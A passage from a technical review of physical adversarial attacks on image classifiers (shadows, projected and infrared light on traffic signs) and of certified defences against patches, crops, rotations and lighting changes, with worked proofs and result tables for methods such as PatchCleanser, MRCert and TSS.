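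In both tests, the researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame. The tests therefore leave out the detector, which might miss the shaded sign or crop it slightly differently and spoil the effect. The attack also requires a single strong light source, whereas overcast skies and streets with several lamps produce weak or overlapping shadows. A shadow can alter a picture in so few ways that the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the classifier gives.

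Shadows move with the sun, so an attacker can choose when a sign will be misread. Zhong and colleagues simulated a fixed piece of cardboard casting a shadow on each of eight German speed limit signs and planned the attack for 8:30 in the morning. It worked on all eight signs, for periods ranging from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The classifier read one 30 km/h sign as 80 for two minutes, then as 20 for 45 seconds, and read it correctly before and after. Someone who checked that sign at noon would find nothing wrong. The moving shadow of a pole or branch could also cause a misreading by accident, but the study did not measure how often this happens.

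Training on pictures with random shadows made the attack less effective but did not stop it. Its success rate fell from 98% to 59% on the American signs and from 90% to 74% on the German ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

### Projected light

A projector gives an attacker more control than a piece of cardboard, and the attacker can switch it off. Nichols and Jasper aimed one at a printed picture of a horse and used a search program to choose the position and colour of a single bright square. The classifier's confidence in "horse" dropped from 98% to 22%. With a toy car, confidence in "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" became the top label.

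They then repeated the test with figurines of all ten CIFAR-10 classes and added two controls, plain white light and a square in a random place. Light disrupted six of the ten classes. For the toy aeroplane, average confidence in the right label fell from 100% to 15% under white light, 11% with a random square and 13% with the square that the program had chosen. The program's search added nothing for the aeroplane, so the light itself caused the harm. The result is therefore closer to a measurement of chance variation than of a clever attack. The test also used a small network that takes 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and the camera and object were fixed in place. Even before the researchers added any light, the classifier's answers varied widely with distance and angle.

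Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, found that most classifiers ignore an even wash of light, and so relied on detailed patterns. The difficulty is that a pattern changes on its way from the computer to the camera. They describe the change at each point of the scene as

colour in the picture = V × M(f) + b

Here f is the colour the computer sends to the projector, M describes how the projector's brightness responds to its input, V is a 3-by-3 table of how the surface reflects and mixes red, green and blue, and b is the background light. Six calibration pictures are enough to estimate these quantities. The attacker works out which changes in the picture would fool the classifier, then solves the formula for f to find what to project. The researchers tried to make a classifier label a book as 15 other things. This method succeeded for 10 of them, and an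 earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole scene succeeded for three.

In the main experiment, Gnanasambandam and colleagues made 16 attempts on each of four objects, each aimed at a wrong label chosen in advance. All 16 succeeded on a cardigan, eight on a basketball, four on a mug and three on a teddy bear, for an overall success rate of 48%. The formula accounts for much of this spread. A shiny surface, or one whose colour is already at full intensity in the picture, responds weakly to added light, so no permitted pattern can change it enough. Outdoors, the projector made a classifier label a metal stop sign as a 30 km/h speed limit. In further tests on a stop sign, the attack still worked when the camera moved by 30 degrees, but failed when the camera zoomed far out or when a very high sensitivity setting saturated many pixels. The researchers concluded that such a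 pattern cannot be made unnoticeable, because it has to be strong enough to survive the projector and the surface.

These are worst-case results, and most assume the attacker fully knows the network. Later work tries to relax these conditions. According to *CAPAA* (2025), earlier projector attacks suited one classifier and one camera position, and often failed against another classifier. *CAPAA* combines several classifiers when computing the pattern. *VIPA* (2026) treats the camera's viewpoint as a separate variable, alongside the projected pattern and the scene, and looks for patterns that work from more than one viewpoint, as an attack on a moving car would require.

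Some cameras respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so an attacker can use it without producing a visible pattern. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) used a persistence-of-vision display, in which rapidly moving lights blend into a picture, to show infrared patterns that an attacker can change or trigger from a distance. The researchers tested two traffic signs and 12 classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres under varied lighting, and report high success rates. The targets were sign classifiers, which earlier sticker attacks also fooled more easily than complete driving systems. The researchers also propose a software detector and a filter that keeps near-infrared light out of the camera. The filter blocks the light before the camera records an image, so it protects the classifier from these patterns however large an L2 change they would have caused.

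## What can be certified against patches?

Certificates against patches assume a limit on the area an attacker can change, rather than on the L2 distance. They hold for any pattern of the permitted size, anywhere in the image.

### The patch threat model and the L2 ball

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, state the patch threat model formally. Let x be the original image, and let r be a grid with a 0 at every pixel inside the patch and a 1 at every pixel outside it. The attacker can produce any image of the form

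x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel and z is any image the attacker likes, so x′ equals x outside the patch and z inside it. The grid r can usually place one square of a fixed size anywhere in the picture. The attacker also knows the network's parameters and how the defence works.

A patch of 35 by 35 pixels covers 2.4% of a 224-by-224 picture and contains 3,675 colour values. Changing all of them from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of √3,675, or 60.6. Over a mid-grey area, where no value can change by more than 0.5, the maximum is 30.3. To cover every such patch, an L2 ball could need a radius of 60.6, about 30 times the largest radius in the ImageNet results for L2 certificates. Some changes with half that L2 distance make people see a different animal.

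A patch certificate doesn't cover everything in an L2 ball either. Changing every value in the picture by 0.001 gives an L2 distance of only 0.39, which is within a radius of 0.5. But this alters all 50,176 pixels, and the patch model allows changes to only 1,225. Neither certificate covers all the images the other does, so protecting a system against both stickers and faint noise requires a separate proof for each.

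In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had certified protection against patches, using faint changes to every pixel. The classifier did somewhat worse than an unprotected network.

### Voting with narrow bands

Levine and Feizi treat a patch as a special case of a sparse attack, in which the attacker changes a limited number of pixels anywhere in the picture. The pixels of a patch must lie next to each other, which makes them easier to avoid. In one of their examples, a classifier receives four randomly chosen pixels from an 8-by-8 picture containing a 3-by-3 patch. The chance that at least one of those pixels comes from the patch is 46%, but it drops to 25% if the four pixels form a 2-by-2 block.

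The most successful version of the method uses vertical bands. The classifier receives one band of width *s* at a time, with all pixels outside the band set to a special "no data" value. One band starts at each column and wraps round at the right edge if needed, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 bands. The classifier votes for a label on each band, though it can also vote for several labels or abstain if the band has no clear content. The label with the most votes wins.

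Suppose that the patch is 35 pixels wide and each band is 19 pixels wide. A band touches the patch if it starts at one of the patch's 35 columns or at one of the 18 columns before it. That makes 53 bands, or *m* + *s* − 1 for a patch of width *m*. The other 171 bands contain no altered pixels, so their votes can't change. At worst, all 53 votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, and each move cuts the lead by two. The leading label is therefore safe if

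lead > 2 × (*m* + *s* − 1) = 2 × 53 = 106 votes

A lead of exactly 106 is also enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the leading label. Otherwise, if two labels split all 224 votes, the winner needs at least 166. If the runner-up has only 10 votes, 117 votes are enough.

The proof doesn't depend on where the patch is, because every position touches the same number of bands. The patch's height doesn't matter either, so the same certificate covers a stripe 35 pixels wide that runs from top to bottom. The program counts every band, so there is no sampling error. Levine and Feizi's earlier defence against sparse attacks had to rely on random samples, because on MNIST it showed the classifier 45 of 784 pixels at a time, and there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose them.

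The method's weakness is that each classification uses only a small part of the picture. A band 19 pixels wide contains 8.5% of it. On ImageNet, with bands of 25 pixels, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of test images against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, with a clean accuracy of only 44.6%. Later voting methods do much better. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three that certify 38% to 41% of ImageNet images against patches of 32 by 32 pixels, with clean accuracies of 69% to 71%.

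Voting also cannot certify patches above a certain size. The required lead grows in proportion to the patch's width, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes the same relationship in PatchGuard, a related defence. With 19-pixel bands, a patch 94 pixels wide can affect 112 votes, so even a unanimous result cannot rule out a tie. Xiang and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's method had fallen to zero at a patch size of 96 pixels.

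### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser lets the classifier use most of the picture. It covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, and moves the mask around until at least one position must have hidden the whole patch. The method works with any image classifier.

The masks have to be larger than the patch, because trying every position would take tens of thousands of runs. With six positions along each side of a 224-pixel picture and a patch 35 pixels wide, the formulas of Xiang and colleagues give

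step between masks = (224 − 35 + 1) / 6, rounded up = 32 pixels

width of each mask = 35 + 32 − 1 = 66 pixels

The first mask covers columns 0 to 65, so it hides any patch that starts at columns 0 to 31. The second starts at column 32 and hides any patch that starts in the next 32 columns, and so on. Doing the same vertically gives 36 masks, each hiding 8.7% of the picture. At least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

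A single round of masking doesn't show which mask that is. On a patched picture, 35 masks may leave part of the patch visible and produce the wrong label, while one produces the right label. The program can't simply trust the odd one out, because an attacker could design a patch that produces a different wrong label under one particular mask. PatchCleanser therefore tests the dissenting labels with a second mask:

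1. Run the classifier under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from the first step.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch, and a mask M covers it. With M in place, the patched picture is identical to the clean picture under M, so the classifier labels it correctly. At least one of the 36 labels is therefore right, so the first step can't return a wrong label.

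The second step can't return a wrong label either. If a mask produces a wrong label, adding M hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the test. The third step returns the most common label. If that label were wrong, M's correct label would have been a dissenting label in the second step and passed the test under every second mask, so the program would have returned it before reaching the third step. Agreement on the correct label under all pairs of masks therefore proves that no single patch of the assumed size can change the answer.

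Certifying one picture takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each of the 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks and one for each of the 36 cases in which both masks are the same. Labelling a picture usually takes far fewer, because clean pictures tend to pass the first step after 36 runs. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 0.67 seconds per picture on one graphics card. A faster setting with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

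Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 83.9%, less than a point below that of the unprotected network. Certified accuracy depends on what the attacker can do:

| Permitted attack | Share of picture | Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 1% | 66.4 |
| One square | 2% | 62.1 |
| One square | 3% | 59.0 |
| One square of 64 by 64 pixels | 8% | 46.1 |
| One square of 112 by 112 pixels | 25% | 20.5 |
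| One rectangle of any proportions (500 images) | up to 1% | 49.8 |
| Two squares (500 images) | 1% each | 45.8 |

Rectangles that cover 1% of the picture range from squares to thin strips across the whole picture, and six mask shapes are enough to cover them all. For example, a rectangle 10 pixels high can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits under a mask shape designed for rectangles 12 pixels high and 83 wide. Allowing any such rectangle lowered certified accuracy by 18 points compared with allowing only a 1% square on the same 500 images.

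Defending against two patches takes more computation. The program needs two masks to hide them and two more to test the result, so the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, there are 82,251 such combinations.

Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. It ensures only that the system will raise an alarm if a patch has changed the label. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the detection method Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, though it somewhat reduced clean accuracy. An attacker can make such a system raise an alarm on every picture, which is a serious problem for a vehicle without a driver to take over. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which extends detection proofs to images that earlier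 methods couldn't certify, including some that the classifier mislabels.

### Traffic signs

PatchCleanser works only if the classifier can still recognise an object with part of it hidden, and classifiers often can't do this with traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a German dataset with 43 kinds of sign. PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of test images against square patches covering 2.4% of the picture when used with a small network, and 4.8% with a larger one, ResNet-50.

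The masks hid the symbols that distinguish one sign from another. In the small network, a mask near the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while the four masks over the centre caused rates of 50% to 59%. A speed limit sign with its digits hidden could be a 30, a 50 or an 80. Since one wrong answer among the 666 prevents certification, the small network had no certified speed limit signs among 651 test images.

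Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra training on masks near the centre. They left the defence and its proof unchanged.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with defence (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Normal | 93.8 | 1.7 | 72.8 |
| Small network | Mask-aware | 93.2 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
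| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1 | 4.8 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 93.7 | 60.0 | 85.7 |

The gains are far too large to be due to chance, even though the researchers trained each network only once and tested 2,000 of the 12,630 images. The last column is less informative because all the patches were digital and the researchers designed them to fool the undefended network, so an attack aimed at the defence could do more damage. The certified figures hold for any digital patch of that size.

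The study doesn't show which clues the trained networks use when the masks hide the middle of a sign. They may use parts of the digits that are still visible, or they may have learned something about the surroundings. If they rely on the surroundings, they might not work on signs photographed elsewhere.

Patch certificates, like certificates for large L2 balls, can cover changes that alter the correct label, as when a speed limit sign is repainted from 30 to 80. If the repainted area fits inside the permitted patch, a certificate for "30" also covers the repainted sign. For patches, this can happen at sizes that current methods already certify.

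### CertMask and the cost of a second round

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to do without the second round of masks. They use smaller masks and place them so densely that every possible patch lies under six of them. If the predictions disagree, the program returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if there is none. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

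The theorems in the paper prove only that the masks cover the patch often enough, not that the voting rule then chooses the correct label. Suppose the six masks covering the patch give the label "stop". An attacker who controls the remaining predictions could leave one more at "stop" and change all the others to "speed limit". "Stop" would then appear seven times, no label would appear exactly six times, and the program would return "speed limit". A certificate has to rule out such a patch, even though it may be hard to make.

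Single masks can prove only detection. If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every mask, no patch can make all the predictions agree on a wrong label. CertMask's 75.5% is close to the highest figure for Minority Reports, which guarantees only detection. Without a proof for CertMask's voting rule, its 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

The saving in computing time is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues say that the number of runs CertMask needs is proportional to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But CertMask uses many more masks. In the test with 2% patches, each mask was 48 pixels wide and each patch about 32. The paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, compared with 666 runs for PatchCleanser's full set of mask pairs.

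### Pictures with several labels

Many systems have to list everything in a picture instead of choosing one label. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a dog?", and applies PatchCleanser to each question. One run of the network produces the answers for all the labels, so the amount of computation hardly grows with the number of labels.

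The separate proofs can be combined into a stronger one if the attacker has only one patch. Suppose a picture contains a dog, a bicycle and some people, and PatchCleanser can't certify any of the three. The dog and the bicycle may be vulnerable only to a patch at the bottom left, and the people only to a patch near the top. One patch can't be in both places, so the system will still find at least one of the three. Jacob and colleagues count how many labels could fail at each patch position and base the guarantee on the position where the most could fail.

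The results are given as average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the system misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, the score on clean pictures was 85.3 with the defence and 91.1 without it. The guaranteed score against a 2% patch was 44.9, and about three points of that came from the argument about patch positions. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, the score on clean pictures was 92.6 and the guaranteed score was 56.0.

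Objects in MS-COCO are often small, so one mask can hide a whole object. The guaranteed score therefore falls quickly as patches grow and is close to zero for a patch covering 32% of the picture.

### Images that already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images. Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to guarantee the label of any individual picture in deployment. A deployed system has no true label to compare against, but it could still check whether all 666 predictions match the classifier's answer on the picture it received.

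Zhou and colleagues prove that this check can't certify a patched picture if the clean original would have passed and the patch has changed the classifier's answer. One of the masks covers the patch and restores the original label, which differs from the answer on the unmasked picture. An attacker therefore can't get a spoofed certificate for such a picture with a single patch of the assumed size. But the system also can't certify the right answer, even when PatchCleanser has recovered it.

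*MRCert* solves this by using more masks. If no pair of masks changes the classifier's answer, the program returns that answer, and certifies it if no set of three masks changes it. If some pair does change the answer, the image may contain a patch, so the program looks for one mask that gives a label no two further masks can change. It returns that label, and certifies it if no three further masks can change it either.

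The extra masks are necessary because the certificate must cover every picture that is one patch away from the one received. If the received picture already contains a patch, some of those pictures contain two. The clean original is also one patch away, so the certified label must be the one *MRCert* would have given the original. This reasoning assumes that each received picture has at most one patch. The certified label can still be wrong if the classifier would have mislabelled the clean picture.

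Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures and compared *MRCert* with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser:

| Result on attacked pictures (%) | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no defence | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct label, PatchCURE | 67.6 | 62.2 |
| Correct label, *MRCert* | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Correct and certified, PatchCURE | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Correct and certified, *MRCert* | 44.2 | 24.8 |
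| Correct and certified where the attack fooled the unprotected network, *MRCert* | 35.1 | 24.8 |

PatchCURE recovered the correct label more often, but it certified none of the pictures on which the attack had fooled the unprotected network. It is the better choice for a system that only needs the best available answer. There is a reason to accept *MRCert*'s lower accuracy when a system must also determine whether an answer can be trusted, for example before a car acts on it.

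The table reports one attack on each picture. For a guarantee against all attacks, the classifier must correctly label the clean picture under every combination of four masks. It did so for 38.7% of ImageNet pictures for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture, which is too slow for video from a moving car.

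### Size, number and edges

All these proofs depend on a patch size chosen in advance. If the real patch is larger, the guarantee no longer applies. Assuming a larger patch is safer and lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but it reduces the number of certified images. Planning for a 64-pixel patch when the real one is 32 pixels wide lowers PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 62.1% to 46.1%. The right size for a particular sticker depends on the camera and its distance from the sticker.

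The number of patches matters as much. An attacker who can put one sticker on a sign can usually add another. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor a leading voting method could certify any 224-by-224-pixel image against two 48-by-48-pixel patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a similar criticism of band voting for medical images, where defects may have irregular shapes, overlap or appear in several places.

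The patch model also assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays exactly the same, which may not hold with a real camera. Blur and resizing spread a sticker's edge over neighbouring pixels, but certifying against a slightly larger patch can cover this. A sticker can also trigger the camera's automatic settings or shift a detector's crop, which changes the rest of the picture. No patch certificate covers these changes, however small.

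A single small patch can't contain the blots from a lens sticker either, because they are spread over several parts of the picture. A shadow is usually too large. The shadow in the earlier table of L2 distances covered a quarter of the picture, the same area as a patch of 112 by 112 pixels. PatchCleanser certifies 20.5% of ImageNet images against a patch that large, but the certificate covers a shadow only if it fits entirely inside the square. A long shadow from a pole may not fit, and a change in daylight won't, because it alters every pixel.

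## What can be certified against crops, rotations and lighting?

A patch certificate limits the area that an attacker can change. Crops, rotations and changes of light alter the whole picture, so certificates against them limit the few numbers that describe the change. Write φ (phi) for the operation and α (alpha) for its setting, so that φ(x, α) is the picture after the change. For brightness, α is the amount added to every pixel value. For a rotation, it is the angle. A transformation certificate for a range S of settings proves that

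f(φ(x, α)) = f(x) for every α in S

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the network and chooses any setting in the range. It doesn't limit L2 distance, so the range can include pictures very far from the original. The range can also include harmless changes and exclude harmful ones where an L2 ball cannot. For example, a range of brightness shifts contains the brighter picture of the 30 km/h sign, but not the repainted sign that reads 80.

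### Brightness as a single number

Li and colleagues published the most complete set of such certificates for photographs in 2021, using a method called TSS (transformation-specific smoothing). TSS uses the same voting procedure as randomized smoothing, but where possible it randomizes the settings of the transformation instead of adding noise to each pixel. For brightness, the program draws one number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, adds it to every pixel value and classifies the result. It repeats this 100,000 times and computes pA from the votes, as in Gaussian smoothing.

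Suppose someone has already brightened the picture by b. Each copy then carries a total shift of b + ε, where ε (epsilon) is the random part. The copies of the brightened picture therefore follow the same bell curve as the copies of the original, moved along by b. The overlap argument behind Gaussian smoothing applies as before, but to one number instead of 150,528, and the label cannot change while

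|b| < σ × Φ⁻¹(pA)

With σ = 0.1 and pA = 0.99, the limit is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a uniform shift of 0.23 has an L2 size of 388 × 0.23, or about 90. Certifying that distance with pixel noise, from the same share of votes, would require a σ 388 times as large, and that much noise would make the picture unrecognisable. A typical brightness copy is only 0.1 lighter or darker than the original, so the classifier can still recognise it.

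The drawback is that the certificate covers only a single line in pixel space through the original image. The guarantee does not apply to changing one pixel by 0.01, because that is not a brightness shift.

Certifying a program against an idealised brightness shift requires no voting. Adding b to every value also raises the picture's average by b, so a program that subtracts the average before classifying gives the same answer at every brightness. Photographs are harder because real changes of brightness do not follow this formula exactly.

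### Clipping at black and white

Software clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1. A value of 0.9 brightened by 0.2 becomes 1.0, and darkening it again by 0.2 gives 0.8. Two clipped shifts therefore do not add up to one shift, and the proof fails. Li and colleagues certify the unclipped version, in which the value would rise to 1.1.

A certificate for brightness shifts of up to 0.23 applies to stored pictures only if all their values lie between 0.23 and 0.77, or if the actual shift is small enough to avoid clipping. Most photographs have darker and lighter areas than that. A small L2 allowance would not cover the effect of clipping. If 5% of the values would overshoot the limit by 0.1, clipping changes the picture by an L2 distance of 388 × √0.05 × 0.1, or 8.7. Li and colleagues suggest treating the cut-off points as further parameters, but their results do not include this.

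A simpler method works for pictures stored in whole grey levels. A shift of 0.23 is about 59 grey levels, so there are only 119 possible shifts, from −59 to +59. Running the classifier on all 119 clipped pictures determines exactly, without statistics, whether any of these shifts changes the prediction. This works because the number of possible shifts is finite, as is the number of possible crops.

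### Changes that combine into one

The brightness proof relied on two shifts in a row being equivalent to a single shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation "resolvable" if applying it twice, with any two settings, gives the same picture as applying it once with some third setting. The third setting must vary smoothly with the second, and different second settings must give different third settings. Randomly transformed copies of an altered picture are then transformed copies of the original with a different distribution of settings, so the proof only has to compare the two distributions.

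Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, fits this description. Squared blur widths add, so a blur 3 pixels wide followed by one 4 pixels wide equals a single blur 5 pixels wide. Since blur can't be negative, a bell curve centred on zero is a poor choice of noise. Li and colleagues found that an exponential distribution, in which small amounts are common and large ones increasingly rare, certified the widest range.

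Suppose the squared width of the random blur follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, and at most 1% of the copies of the original picture are labelled wrongly. An attacker then blurs the picture by 6 pixels, a squared width of 36. An exponential distribution has the same shape from any starting point onwards, so the copies of the attacked picture match the copies of the original with a squared width of at least 36. These make up e^(−3.6), or 2.7%, of the original's copies. Even if all the wrongly labelled copies were among them, wrong labels would get at most 1/2.7, or 37%, of the attacked picture's votes, and the right label would still win.

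Contrast multiplies every pixel value by the same factor. Contrast and brightness together are also resolvable, but the proof needs an extra step because the contrast factor rescales the brightness shift.

The argument has a flaw for sideways and vertical shifts. Li and colleagues fill the gap at the edge with a mirror image of the neighbouring pixels and assume that two successive shifts equal one shift by their sum. But moving a row with the values 1, 2, 3 one place to the right gives 1, 1, 2, and moving it back gives 1, 2, 2. The two moves would cancel out in a circular shift, but here the 3 is lost. The reported certified accuracy of 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels therefore lacks a valid proof for pictures padded this way.

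### Rotation, scaling and interpolation error

Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees. After a rotation, most pixels fall between the positions of the old ones, so software computes their values by blending neighbours, and a second rotation blends them again. Enlarging or shrinking a picture has the same effect. This interpolation error is hard to see, but it means that neither rotation nor scaling is resolvable, so voting over random angles does not give an exact guarantee.

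TSS returns to L2 balls for these changes and uses many of them. The program places balls along the curve of rotated pictures, closely enough to cover it:

1. Choose a series of angles across the range and rotate the picture to each one.
2. Certify each rotated picture with ordinary pixel noise. All must receive the original label. Call the smallest certified radius R.
3. Compute M, an upper limit on the L2 distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest of the chosen ones.
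4. If M is smaller than R, every angle in the range has the same label.

The third step has to cover infinitely many angles. Between each pair of chosen angles, the program rotates the picture to many intermediate angles and measures how far each result is from the pictures at the chosen angles. A Lipschitz bound on the rotation, not the network, then limits how much the squared distance can rise between two measurements. The bound grows with each pixel's distance from the centre, since outer pixels move farther, and with the contrast between the pixels along its path. The intermediate rotations take little compute because they never go through the network, and the same M works for any classifier.

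By a rough estimate, the method needs some 1,400 balls to cover a range of 60 degrees. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, and rotating by one degree moves the image inside it by about 1.4 pixels (RMS). If a one-pixel shift of the full picture measures 19.4, as in the earlier table, one degree of rotation measures about 24, so a ball with a radius of 0.5 covers about 0.02 degrees on either side. Each ball requires up to 10,000 noisy copies, although the program moves on as soon as a radius is large enough and stops at the first angle that fails.

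### ImageNet results in 2021

Li and colleagues tested TSS on 500 ImageNet images, so the percentages below have a margin of error of about four points. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Change | Certified range | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, unclipped | ±0.4 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 45 seconds |
| Gaussian blur | Width up to 6 pixels | 59.2 | 51.6 | 46 seconds |
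| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 72.2 | 61.4 | 5 minutes |
| Rotation | ±30° | 46.2 | 30.4 | 39 minutes |
| Scaling | ±30% | 50.8 | 26.4 | 20 minutes |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30°, ±0.2 | 45.8 | 26.8 | 41 minutes |
| Scaling and brightness | ±30%, ±0.3 | 50.8 | 23.4 | 23 minutes |
| Rotation, brightness and any L2 change | ±30°, ±0.2, L2 up to 0.05 | 45.8 | 26.6 | 58 minutes |

The TSS network is only about two points less accurate on clean images than an undefended network, and its guaranteed accuracy is at least 70.0% under every unclipped brightness shift in the range.

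Certifying against rotation and scaling reduces accuracy much more because it requires pixel noise. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy in the rotation test was 55.6%, but the radii were so small that only 9.8% of images were both correct and certified. At σ = 1.0, the radii were larger, but clean accuracy fell to 32.2%, and certified accuracy was 20.0%. The table shows σ = 0.5, the best of the three settings.

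Under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the undefended network still classified 37.0% of images correctly and the TSS network 37.8%. Under scaling attacks, the undefended network did better, with 49.8% correct compared with 36.4% for the TSS network. A system's owner who used TSS would gain a guarantee against scaling but get fewer correct answers, even under attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to two facts: a single rotation or scaling is a weak attack, and noise reduces accuracy.

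The rotation proof also starts from the unrotated picture, which is available in test data. In use, a camera may capture a picture that is already tilted, and rotating it back does not restore the original exactly. An earlier method, IndivSPT, starts from the received picture and certifies that the original would have had the same label.

### Checking every crop

A crop can start only at a whole pixel, so a 224-pixel crop of a 256-pixel picture has 256 − 224 + 1 = 33 possible positions in each direction, or 33² = 1,089 altogether. If the classifier gives all 1,089 crops the same label, that proves no choice of crop can change the label. This proof has no sampling error and works for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. It also needs far fewer runs than a typical smoothing certificate, which uses 100,000 noisy copies.

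The check also covers small camera movements. Suppose the system always classifies the central crop, and the camera turns so that the scene moves by up to 16 whole pixels in each direction. The central crop of the new picture is then one of the 1,089 crops of the old one. This assumes that the whole scene moves together and that its brightness stays the same.

Larger families of crops are still finite. A 256-pixel picture contains 63,365 square crops between 200 and 256 pixels wide. Software resizes each to 224 pixels in a fixed way, so interpolation causes no difficulty. *TSS* includes a comparison with VeriVis, an older method that checks every position. VeriVis certified 43.2% of ImageNet images against shifts of up to 100 pixels, which allow about 31,000 positions. Unlike the smoothing result for the same range, this figure does not depend on shifts adding up.

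Exhaustive checking shows whether a classifier is stable but does not make it stable. Shifman and Weiss measured how often shifts of up to nine pixels changed DINOv2's label, and their results imply that it could pass a check of all 1,089 crops on at most 84.2% of their images.

### Robust Inference by Crop Selection

The fixed rule that Shifman and Weiss propose for choosing a crop is called Robust Inference by Crop Selection. It looks for the same part of the scene each time, and the classifier receives only that part:

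1. Compute a score for every crop of a chosen size, using a fixed formula that depends only on the pixels inside the crop.
2. Discard any crop at the edge of the range of positions and any that does not score higher than all eight of its neighbours.
3. Classify the remaining crop with the highest score.

When the picture moves by one pixel, nearly all the crops are still present, one position further along, with the same scores. If the same crop still scores highest, the classifier receives exactly the same array as before. The score does not have to locate the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after division. Another uses a filter that responds to a bright area with dark surroundings.

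The method fails if the winning crop leaves the picture or if a new crop with a higher score enters. Let n be the width of the picture, k the width of the crop and Δ the largest permitted shift in pixels. If the highest score is equally likely to occur at any position, the chance that an attacker can change the answer is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

For 140-pixel crops of a 224-pixel picture and shifts of up to one pixel, the original and its shifted versions contain 87² = 7,569 different crops, of which 83² = 6,889 appear in every version. The attacker fails if the highest-scoring crop is one of these shared crops, which happens at least 91% of the time. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the guarantee drops to 42%.

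The bound is a probability over many pictures and depends on an assumption about the scores. It does not certify an individual picture, because the picture does not show what will enter the frame when the camera turns. The measured results were better than the bound, partly because a good classifier often gives the same label to two different crops.

| DINOv2 | Accuracy (%) | Label changed by worst 1-pixel shift (%) | Nearest neighbour changed by worst 1-pixel shift (%) | Label changed by worst shift of up to 9 pixels (%) |
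|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 84.1 | 6.6 | 37.6 | 15.8 |
| With crop selection, random pattern | 82.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| With crop selection, bright-centre filter | 82.4 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 10.6 |

DINOv2 lost less than two points of accuracy, although a 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of the picture. ConvNeXt-L, another image network, lost about five points. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method instead takes 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel pictures, as standard preprocessing does. But this leaves only 33 possible crop positions in each direction, so the guaranteed figure for a one-pixel shift falls from 91% to (31/35)², or 78%.

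The method is exact for circular shifts by whole pixels. Every crop is still present after such a shift, so the method always selects the same one, and DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9%. Neither version covers shifts by a fraction of a pixel, because these change the values inside every crop.

### Camera motion

When a camera moves to a new position, near objects shift more in the picture than distant ones, and some objects disappear behind others. Shifting and rotating the original picture can't reproduce this. For a flat surface, though, a formula called a homography converts any view into any other, given the camera's position and angle in each. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to certify classifiers of road signs, runways and other flat scenes.

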